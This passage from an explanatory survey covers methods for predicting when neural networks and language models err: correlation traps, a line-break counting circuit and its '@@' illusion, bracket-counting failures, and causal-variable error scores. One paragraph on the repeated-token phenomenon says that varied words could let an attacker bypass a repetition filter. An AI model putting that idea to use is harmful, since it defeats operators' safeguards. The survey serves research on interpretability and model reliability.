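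The free energy does better, but only after they set aside the two groups in which it fails. They also report correlations of −0.66 and −0.77 for two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5. Each family had only six models, and a rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be statistically significant. In image classifiers, the score also followed the rise and fall of test error during training, but only when they set the free parameter using the point at which test error was lowest, which requires test data.

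### Same accuracy, different alpha

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether a good alpha is necessary or sufficient for a good network. They trained 100 small digit classifiers, which averaged 96.8% accuracy and had typical alphas of about 4 to 5. They then reset one layer at a time, to its own starting weights or to new random ones.

Many networks stayed accurate after a middle layer was reset to its initial weights, although that layer's alpha moved far outside the range of 2 to 6. New random weights ruined other networks but left alpha at around 5. A small share of 10,000 untrained layers also had an alpha within that range.

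One possible defense of alpha doesn't explain the ruined networks whose alpha still looked healthy. It holds that a layer with its starting weights is untrained, so a high alpha is correct, and the network didn't need that layer.

Mason-Williams and colleagues go too far in concluding that such metrics are unrelated to performance. Resetting a layer produces networks that ordinary training wouldn't, and among ordinary networks a marker can predict well without causing what it predicts, as premature heartbeats predict sudden death. In Loftus's first experiment, alpha was clearly predictive. The layer-resetting result is a stronger objection to researchers who use alpha to decide which layers to prune or how fast to train each one, because they treat alpha as worth improving in itself.

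### Correlation traps and the late loss of generalization

In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) randomly shuffle all the weights within a layer and then compute the eigenvalues. Shuffling destroys any arrangement the layer has learned, so the eigenvalues should fall inside the random band. They call any eigenvalue clearly above the band a correlation trap.

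They looked for traps in networks that show grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later does well on new examples. When they trained the networks for long enough, accuracy on new examples fell again while training accuracy stayed close to perfect. They call this last phase anti-grokking. Anti-grokking occurred in a digit classifier with 1,000 training images, a small transformer that learned modular addition (as on a clock face), and a GPT-2-style model that learned to combine made-up facts.

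In the addition model, test accuracy averaged 40% before grokking, 97% after it and 68% in the late phase. Weight matrices averaged no traps in the first two phases and 4.9 in the late phase. Traps therefore distinguish a network that hasn't yet learned the rule from one that has lost it, which training and test accuracy at a single moment might not. The separation isn't always perfect. In one check on the digit classifier, the whole network had about two traps during the good phase and 34 in the late one.

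This is mostly detection rather than forecasting, because the traps appeared at about the time accuracy began to fall. In one layer of the digit classifier, a large outlier was already present just before the collapse, but one case isn't enough to establish how much warning traps give.

To test whether traps cause the failure, Prakash and Martin took a digit classifier whose test accuracy had fallen to 50.33% and trained it for another 3,000 passes through the data in three ways:

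| Treatment | Final test accuracy | Traps left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.75% | 37.8 |
| Editing the largest weights | 58.92% | 10.6 |
| Removing the traps | 64.46% | 2.2 |

The researchers removed a trap by deleting the outlying component from the shuffled matrix and then reversing the shuffle. This improved accuracy by almost 14 points over ordinary training, which is good evidence that the traps caused some of the damage. But editing the largest weights achieved about 60% of that gain. Accuracy also stayed far below the roughly 89% that similar networks averaged in their good phase, so much of the loss had some other cause or could no longer be reversed.

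The role of large weights isn't surprising. Once the weights have been shuffled, the number of traps can depend only on which values the layer contains, and extreme values are an obvious source of outliers. Prakash and Martin argue that traps are more than a few large weights, since zeroing the largest weights, one for each trap, reduced the count only from 38.2 to 22.8. That rules out an explanation based on a few dozen weights, but a larger number of unusually big weights could still explain the traps.

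Some traps hurt accuracy, some improve it and some have no effect. To find the influential ones without real data, Prakash and Martin feed the network random inputs and measure how much its outputs change when they remove a trap. In the three kinds of network, this score had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 with the change in test error. The score can't be negative, so finding out whether a trap is harmful or useful still requires labeled examples.

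### Traps in a large language model

Prakash and Martin also counted traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI has published, and found many in some layers. The anomaly therefore isn't limited to small networks trained for unusually long. The counts also show which layers contain more extreme weights than the random baseline allows for.

Finding traps in the gpt-oss models does not show that either has overfitted, since large models may have many harmless traps. In the small networks, the researchers could watch accuracy fall as the traps appeared, but for gpt-oss they had only the finished weights. They didn't remove any traps to see what changed, and they had no count from a comparable model known to be sound.

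Even if researchers knew a trap was harmful, they could not tell from it which prompts the model will get wrong or what it will answer instead. Finding out would probably require running the model and changing parts of it, as they did with the digit classifier. When they fed the overfitted network random noise, it nearly always answered "5", and replacing one trap with random values made it much less biased toward that digit on real test pictures. They have not yet done similar experiments on gpt-oss.

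## A counting circuit and the errors it predicted

Working out how a language model does a task can reveal a particular prompt that it will get wrong. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed this for one small task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). They studied how an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decides where to break a line of text, then used what they learned to write a prompt that disrupts the decision. Li and colleagues cite this as an earlier example of predicting behaviour on new inputs.

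Many documents, such as source code and old emails, keep their lines within a fixed width. A model that continues such a document has to predict a newline when the next word won't fit. The model receives tokens, not characters, and nothing in the text states the width. In the main example, the first two lines suggest a limit of about 50 characters, and the third so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would bring the line to 46 characters, so the model should write the word on the same line.

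### Counting the characters

Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of the features track the number of characters since the last newline. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Because the ranges overlap, the features together give a fairly precise count.

The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of the variation among them. The title's "manifolds" are curves like this one, not clouds of feature vectors for a class. A straight line would work less well because the counts would either span an enormous range or sit too close together to tell apart.

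Attention heads in the first two layers build this count, starting from the last newline. A typical head attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the attention left on the newline roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The head's output amounts to that number times an average token length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads cover different distances. Five heads in the first layer predict the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across two layers reach 0.97.

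Two experiments show that the model uses this count. When the researchers deleted the directions that hold it from one early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline. They also edited the count at the end of the aluminum prompt:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $a$ is the original activation and $\mu_c$ is the average activation for tokens at count $c$. Changing just the six directions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The count is therefore a causal variable.

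### Comparing the count with the line width

Newline tokens have their own set of features, which record the length of the line that has just ended. Several "boundary heads" compare this width with the current count. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on a score. If $c_i$ is the vector for a count of $i$ and $w_k$ is the vector for a width of $k$, the relevant part of the score is

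$$(W_Q c_i) \cdot (W_K w_k),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the head has learned. The score is high when the two transformed vectors point the same way.

The matrices in effect rotate one curve relative to the other. Suppose, as a simplification, that each character corresponds to a turn of 2° around a circle, and the head turns the count by an extra 10°. A count of 45 then points at 100°, the same direction as a width of 50. The score peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. In Claude, the count and width vectors are at first only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (1 means the same direction). After the head's transformation, the similarity reaches almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width.

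One boundary head isn't enough to estimate how many characters remain. The first head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model combines it with the outputs of heads that have other offsets. The researchers repeated both experiments on the combined estimate. As before, deleting it had a large effect only on newlines, and editing it changed the probability of a line break.

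After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there had to be others. This tested their explanation, but the prediction was about the network's internals rather than its answers.

### Deciding whether the word fits

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. Adding the two vectors places each combination at a different point, and a flat boundary separates combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In the aluminum prompt, eight characters remain and the next word needs nine, so the point lies on the "break" side. On real text, this boundary distinguished places that needed a newline from places that didn't with an AUROC of 0.91.

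The researchers also found a feature that activates only when the next word would overrun the line. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for the approaching boundary and a feature for saying "aluminum".

The evidence for this step is weaker than for the count because it comes mainly from tracing features and fitting the boundary, without a comparable edit. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model must do something more complicated for words made of several tokens. They also don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

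### From the mechanism to an illusion

To find a weakness, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. One was the git diff, a format that shows what has changed between two versions of a file and uses "@@" as a delimiter. In diffs, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline attended to "@@" instead. This can be useful in a diff, because the text to be measured may start after the delimiter. In ordinary prose, attending to "@@" would make the heads measure from the wrong place.

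The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. Before the insertion, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. The insertion substantially disrupted this prediction, and the heads divided their attention between the earlier newline and the "@@", as expected. Gurnee and colleagues call the effect a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which added arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

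As a control, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few strings had a large effect, and most of these were also common in code, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the line break more.

The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, with the options listed in either order. If the part after "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model correctly chose the alternative, as one would expect if it measured only the part after "@@".

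The original result might also have occurred because code-like symbols make the passage look like code, where different rules for line breaks apply. In that case, the heads' attention to the symbols would be incidental. The comparison task makes this explanation less likely. A more direct test would be to stop the heads from attending to "@@" and check whether the newline prediction returns, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report doing this.

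### How useful the forecast was

The researchers identified a particular input, predicted which part of the computation would go wrong, and then observed the failure. None of the markers in the earlier cases can be used to make such a specific prediction. But the mechanism gives no estimate of how often Claude misplaces line breaks in normal use, and a misplaced break next to a stray "@@" would rarely matter.

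Ordinary testing would probably have missed the failure. When Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on 200 wrapped prose passages, it predicted newlines well by the third line, and such passages rarely contain "@@". However, a tester could have found the problem by inserting random symbols, without examining the model's internals. The control experiment was such a test, and it found several disruptive strings that the researchers hadn't derived from the mechanism. Because they understood the mechanism, the researchers knew where to look, which would be more valuable in a task with too many possible inputs to try.

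The mechanism was also unusually easy to study because Claude does the task well, the hidden quantities are plain numbers, and researchers can rewrap any text to vary them. Even so, a first attempt with probes and patching failed, partly because the researchers didn't know they needed to distinguish the line's current length from its maximum width. They say the geometric analysis takes a lot of researcher time and is hard to extend to concepts that aren't simple quantities.

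It's unclear whether the forecast applies to other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several open models on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks, while Gemma-2-9B predicted 78%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-410m reached 64% and the much larger GPT-2-XL only 20%. Most of the better models had a curve of character counts like Claude's, but it was never clearest in the first two layers. T-Tech used probes but no interventions, and didn't test the illusion.

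### Two more failures predicted from a mechanism

A simpler circuit led to more practical predictions. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. One task was to close a list with one bracket if it was flat, or two if it was nested inside another list.

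The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But an average is a poor way to count, and Gao and colleagues derived two failures from it:

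- An unmatched opening bracket earlier in the file, for instance in a comment, should raise the average. The flat list now scores 0.2, so the model should wrongly close it with two brackets.
- A long list should dilute the average. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a nested list with one bracket.

Both failures occurred. The second also appeared in ordinary dense models of similar ability, so it is probably not a side effect of the unusual training. Predicting it is more useful than predicting the illusion because long lists are common in real code and, given the mechanism, errors should increase with length. A careful tester might well have tried long lists anyway, but would have had less reason to try a bracket in a comment.

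Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day interpreting each by hand. Most of the expense is computing power, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of the same ability. The researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the strongest systems.

A third case started from a known failure. Language models asked to repeat one word many times often drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this to how models process the first token of a text. An early layer marks the first token, and a few neurons then amplify it so that it attracts a lot of attention later on. In a long run of identical words, the early layer can't distinguish the repeated words from a first token, so it marks them too, and the neurons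 amplify them.

In LLaMA-2, different attention heads mark different groups of words. Yona and colleagues inferred that a sequence of different words from one group should have the same effect, which would let an attacker bypass a filter that blocks repetition. Some short sequences did produce the abnormal amplification. The researchers did not measure how often this made the model's output go wrong, so the evidence is stronger for the internal effect than for the failure itself. They also used the mechanism to design a repair that holds the output of one responsible neuron at a normal value. In three models, the repair changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

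### Circuits that leave out the errors

Despite these successes, a circuit can pass the usual tests and still fail to predict the model's errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, using sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". They replaced the activity outside each proposed circuit with average values and compared the circuit's answers with the whole model's. Four circuits, one found by hand and three by automated methods, matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The circuits gave the right answer on most of the prompts the model got wrong.

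The gap did not appear in every case. On a task about documenting Python functions, one automated circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. But in the sentence task, the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared only prompts where the model was about equally confident.

Parts of the network that contribute little to the right answers can cause many of the wrong ones. Gurnee and colleagues found the "@@" illusion by studying the counting heads outside the line-breaking task, since nothing in ordinary wrapped prose would have suggested it. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues restored the output of selected attention heads at particular positions in the sentence. On new sentences, the share of errors that the hand-found circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. But they needed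 examples of the model's errors to choose which heads to restore, and a forecaster wouldn't have examples of a failure no one has seen yet.

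## Predicting a language model's wrong answers from causal variables

Even a circuit that reproduces only a model's correct answers can help forecast its errors. A forecaster can check whether the mechanism behind the correct answers is working on a new prompt, and predict an error if it isn't. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2025, and their experiment is the most direct evidence that causal knowledge helps predict errors on out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

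They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, would answer each prompt correctly. They assumed that a model that is consistently right on a task has a systematic way of solving it, and that it will probably be right on an unfamiliar version of the task if it uses the same solution. So they first used in-distribution (ID) prompts that the model answered correctly to locate the solution inside the model, then checked whether the model used it on other prompts.

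### Locating a variable in the price-range task

In one task, the prompt asks whether an item's price falls within a range, for example whether $12 is between $5 and $10. A systematic solution computes two intermediate results, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers "yes" only if both are true. Researchers call such a description a high-level causal model. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier interpretability research.

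The next step is to find out whether the network computes these results, and where. An intermediate result is usually spread across many activations rather than held in a single neuron, so distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a small set of directions in the activations that together carry the result. It tests them with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching limited to those directions.

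Let $h_b$ be the activations for one prompt, called the base, and $h_s$ those for another prompt, called the source. The columns of the matrix $R$ are the chosen directions, which are perpendicular and have length 1. The base prompt then continues with

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

This replaces the part of $h_b$ that lies along the chosen directions with the matching part of $h_s$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose each vector has only two activations, with $h_b = (2, 1)$ and $h_s = (3, 4)$, and the only chosen direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The component along this direction is 2 for the base and 5 for the source. The formula gives $(3.8, 3.4)$, whose component along the direction is 5, as in the source, and whose component at right angles to it is 1, as in the base.

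For example, suppose the base prompt has a price of $12 and a range of $5 to $10, and the source prompt has a price of $4 and a range of $2 to $6. The base item passes the lower-bound check but fails the upper one, so the answer is "no". The source item passes both. Copying the upper-bound result into the base should change its answer to "yes". Copying the lower-bound result should leave it at "no", because the base item already passes that check. An intervention that carried over the source's answer would wrongly change it to "yes" in the second case.

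DAS adjusts $R$, without changing the network, until the interventions produce the expected answers as often as possible. Huang and colleagues trained $R$ on 10,000 pairs of correctly answered prompts. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions that produce the answer the high-level model predicts. In Llama, they located the lower-bound result in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound result in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. Llama also seemed to skip the second check and answer "no" if the item failed the first.

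### From a variable to a warning

The more successful of the two methods that Huang and colleagues propose is counterfactual simulation. For a new prompt, it works like this:

1. Run the model and record its answer, along with the activations that hold the variable.
2. Insert those activations into several base prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Use the high-level model to work out what each base prompt's answer should now be, given the value that the new answer implies.
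4. Take the share of base prompts whose answers match.

Suppose the new prompt gives prices in lira, and the model answers "yes", 7 lira is between 5 and 10. That answer implies that the item passed both checks, so inserting the lower-bound result from the lira prompt's activations into a dollar prompt whose item is too cheap should change "no" to "yes". If this happens in 19 of 20 such prompts, the score is 0.95 and the lira answer is probably right. If it happens in only 8, the score is 0.4, and the activations don't clearly represent a passed check, so the model may have reached "yes" in a less reliable way.

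Huang and colleagues say the expected value can come from either the model's answer or the prompt. Only the first is useful in practice, because anyone who can work out the right value from the prompt can also work out the right answer.

In value probing, the second method, researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the directions that DAS found. They train it only on prompts that the model answered correctly, and the method needs no base prompts at prediction time. The warning score is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value. If the classifier gives "passed" 0.97 and "failed" 0.03, the value is clear and the model's answer is probably right. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 suggest that the model hasn't computed the variable properly.

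The researchers compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. Confidence scores use the probability the model assigned to its own output, either to the first few tokens or to those that state the answer. Correctness probes are linear probes trained directly on examples of right and wrong answers, so unlike the two causal methods, they need known errors. Researchers usually place these probes at the last token of the prompt out of habit rather than because they know what the model computes there.

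### Results under ten shifts

Huang and colleagues used five tasks. Besides the price task, the model had to pick the name that appears only once in a sentence, say which country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam collection, and obey an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter. For each task, they chose two changes to the prompts that lowered accuracy but kept the right answer, or the way to find it, the same. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last three columns give AUROC, and the confidence column gives the best of four variants in each row.

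| Task | Change to the prompt | Model accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Price range | Typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.875 | 0.777 | 0.840 |
| Unrepeated name | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Unrepeated name | Reworded question | 98% → 71% | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
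| Country of a city | Japanese template | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Country of a city | Examples all from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple choice | Options named Alfa, Bravo etc. | 65% → 60% | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.784 |
| Multiple choice | Misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter | Longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
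| Harry Potter | Reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. This seems to mean percentage points of AUROC, since simulation averages 0.862 over the ten shifts and the best single earlier method, confidence in the first few tokens, averages 0.723. Simulation's average lead over the best earlier method for each shift is only about 6 points, but choosing that method for each shift would require labeled OOD data.

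The Harry Potter task shows how hard that choice would be. The model must say which book a passage comes from, but the instruction forbids it to reveal any knowledge of the series. On the original prompts, confidence in the answer tokens was a mediocre predictor, scoring 0.664. With longer passages it was the best predictor, at 0.931, and with a reworded question it scored 0.491, no better than guessing. Neither result could have been predicted from the original score.

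On in-distribution prompts, ordinary probes often matched or beat counterfactual simulation. In the price task, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for simulation. When the currency sign was changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and simulation only to 0.856, so a comparison on in-distribution prompts alone would have favored the method that did worse after the change.

Part of the gain comes from knowing which part of the network to probe. The last-token probe averaged 0.714 over the ten shifts, and the same kind of probe placed on the causal variables averaged 0.781. So the location accounts for a little under half of the difference between the last-token probe and counterfactual simulation. In the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable is at the last token, so the two probes are practically the same. Value probing averaged 0.745, not much better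 than confidence.

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of one shift. In the city task, the prompt starts with two examples of cities and their countries, and the researchers took both examples from a single country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy was 89%, and the best confidence score did as well as simulation (both 0.93). With cities in Suriname, accuracy dropped to 72% and the best confidence score to 0.739, while simulation stayed at 0.931. Confidence thus became a worse guide as the model made more errors, which is when a warning matters most. (The main results table lists an accuracy of 78% for the Suriname shift, but the detailed results give that figure for Panama.)

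Their explanation is that only features the model uses to reach its answer can reliably indicate whether the answer is right. Non-causal features can also predict well, as the attention patterns in Li and colleagues' bracket experiment show. But a probe trained on a few thousand familiar prompts can pick up any feature that happens to accompany errors on those prompts, such as something tied to the dollar sign, and that association can disappear when the prompt changes.

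### When the mechanism is only partly known

The price and name tasks suit the method unusually well because researchers already knew how language models solve them. A few lines of code could also check the answers, so nobody needs a warning score for these tasks. The multiple-choice questions are closer to a realistic use, but simulation mostly loses its advantage on them. On in-distribution prompts, simulation had an AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence. Simulation was slightly behind the best rival under one of the two shifts and slightly ahead under the other.

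MMLU covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and its questions share little except their format. Huang and colleagues used the position of the chosen option in the list as their causal variable. It can reveal errors in how the model tracks its selected option, but probably not errors in its algebra. They argue that even this partial knowledge is useful, and that automated interpretability tools could eventually propose high-level models for other tasks, though they did not test such tools in this paper.

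The method also assumes that a model solves every version of a task in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on this. It found circuits for different variants of the same task and tested each circuit on the other variants. Only 43 of 136 pairs worked in both directions, and some failed in both, though no arithmetic pairs did. If a model answers a reworded question correctly in a different way, counterfactual simulation will wrongly predict an error.

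### Why a high IIA is not enough

On ID prompts, Huang and colleagues found that variables with higher IIA, which DAS had located better, predicted errors with higher AUROC. This relation broke down as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers controlled the answer almost perfectly but predicted OOD errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the city task, for example, a variable that always recorded the city's name correctly would control the answer, but it would not show whether the model later recalled the wrong country.

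A high IIA can also mislead readers about the mechanism itself. *Test, then Route* (2026) examined prompts that state a rule of the form "if this condition holds, answer A, otherwise answer B". In three models, DAS found directions that switched the answer between A and B with an IIA of 1.00. The directions stopped working when the experimenters replaced A and B with a new pair of words. Only this test revealed that the directions were tied to particular words and were not a general switch between the rule's two branches.

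*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted extra pathways in language models and examined interventions that had produced the expected answer. For some interventions, removing a planted pathway flipped the answer back, which showed that these were false successes that depended on the pathway. A common safeguard is to check how far the edited activations are from natural ones. On one task, two such measures identified the false successes less well than guessing would, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, because the false successes had activations closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did.

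### Using the scores in practice

For an answer of $N$ tokens and $K$ base prompts, counterfactual simulation takes about $N \times K$ runs through the network, compared with $N$ for a confidence score. In the price task, the model explains its reasoning, and Huang and colleagues used up to 98 tokens of its output. With 16 base prompts, predicting whether one answer is wrong would take up to 1,568 runs. They did not try the method on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama because it required too much compute. On a 13-billion-parameter model, they tested it only on ID prompts from the city task, where it reached 0.877 and the best confidence score reached 0.649.

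The balanced test sets also make the scores look more useful than they would be in deployment. An AUROC of 0.856, the result for the changed currency sign, roughly corresponds to a threshold that catches 77% of errors and wrongly flags 23% of correct answers. The model gets 9% of these prompts wrong, so among 1,000 prompts the threshold would flag about 69 of the 90 errors and 209 of the 910 correct answers. Only about a quarter of its warnings would be right. That might be good enough for choosing which answers a person should check, but not for rejecting answers automatically.

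The method scores one answer at a time, after the model has produced it. It doesn't predict which untried prompts will cause errors, which Gurnee and colleagues did with the "@@" illusion. It also doesn't rank networks, which is the purpose of Chou and colleagues' geometric markers. Circuits can be used to rank networks too. *Inside-Out* uses circuits in vision transformers to select the best model for unlabeled data and to monitor its performance after deployment.

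### Tests on newer models

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both causal methods to two more recent open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct, answering with a single "yes" or "no". The models judged poorly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on working and faulty programs) between 57% and 74%. The researchers trained predictors of which verdicts were right and tested them in the programming language used for training and in another language. The table gives the average AUROC.

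| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The results for Qwen resemble those for Llama. All three trained methods performed equally well in the original language, but the two causal methods' performance dropped much less in a new one. Value probing outperformed the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a statistically significant lead.

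A bigger shift removed even Qwen's advantage. Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. All the trained methods, causal or not, fell to between 0.453 and 0.485, below plain confidence at 0.552. When trained on the practical tasks and tested on the puzzles, the causal methods reached 0.680 and 0.695, about level with confidence at 0.669. So someone who doesn't know how the new data will differ can't count on the causal methods to keep working.

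Most of the remaining signal reflects the problem rather than the particular program. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, all of Qwen's trained methods had an AUROC of about 0.62 in a new language. The scores can help identify problems whose solutions the model judges badly, but they are much less useful for finding which of ten solutions to a problem it has misjudged.

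They also checked whether any small set of directions would work as well as those found by DAS. In Qwen, value probing on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in a new language, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the six that DAS found. This is good evidence that the causal analysis helped. In gpt-oss, however, the layers with an IIA of 0.91 to 0.95 predicted no better than random directions, while some layers with a much lower IIA predicted better. This is a more serious version of the problem Huang and colleagues had noticed, because a researcher using IIA to choose layers would have chosen the wrong ones.

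In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026), Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues tried a causal measure that doesn't require a high-level model of the task. They estimate which word the later layers most strongly favor just before the model answers, then push the activations toward or away from that word in small steps until the answer changes in meaning. The score is the size of the smallest push that changes the meaning, and a low score suggests a fragile answer. On five question sets and three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.75.

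By itself, this score is often worse than ordinary confidence measures. On trivia questions it reached 0.71 to 0.75, while the entropy of the output tokens reached 0.78 to 0.83. Combining the two usually helped a little, but on medical exam questions it made the predictions slightly worse for all three models. Komanduri and colleagues did not test the score under a distribution shift, where causal measures are supposed to do better.

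An ongoing competition, described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), sets a harder test. Contestants must predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. For example, a program can change the side lengths in a geometry problem and compute the new answer. On one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe on the last input token was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither baseline uses a causal variable. To apply the method of Huang and colleagues, contestants would first need a high-level model of how a network solves olympiad problems, a process far harder to describe than comparing a price with two bounds.

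## Attention patterns that predict a rule without producing it

Huang and colleagues found that the features a model uses to reach its answer predict its errors most reliably. Li and colleagues found that a feature can also predict a behaviour without helping to produce it. In their networks, certain attention patterns predict a particular rule, yet removing one kind of pattern makes the networks follow that rule more closely. The workshop paper *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of the experiment, and the researchers later added a second task in English.

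### Two rules that fit the same training data

In the main task, a network reads a string of brackets and accepts or rejects it. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts a string if

$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened:

$$o(j) \geq c(j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

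Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()))". They disagree about "())(", which the counting rule accepts because it has two brackets of each kind, and the nesting rule rejects because its third symbol closes a bracket that never opened. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The 1,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) strings satisfied only the counting rule. Li and colleagues treat rejection as the right answer, so a network that follows the nesting rule has an OOD accuracy of 100% and one that follows the counting rule has 0%.

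The experiment used 270 small transformers, each with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 networks, which differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution (ID) strings.

Sixty-six networks accepted every OOD string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90% on the OOD strings. Random choices in training also affected OOD accuracy. In the most extreme case, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data moved it by more than 90 points.

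A third group of 18 networks accepted an OOD string if its first symbol was an opening bracket, a rule the researchers had not planned for. They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the OOD strings start with a closing bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ID strings, where it would be right only about three-quarters of the time. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks learned to override it only on familiar strings. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had passed through a phase with the same OOD accuracy, which supports this explanation.

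Rule-following was less all-or-nothing than the researchers describe. Only 53% of the networks met their criterion, which was settling on an OOD accuracy of at most 20% or at least 80%. In the forecasts below, a network counts as following the nesting rule if it rejects more than half of the OOD strings.

### Reading the rule from attention

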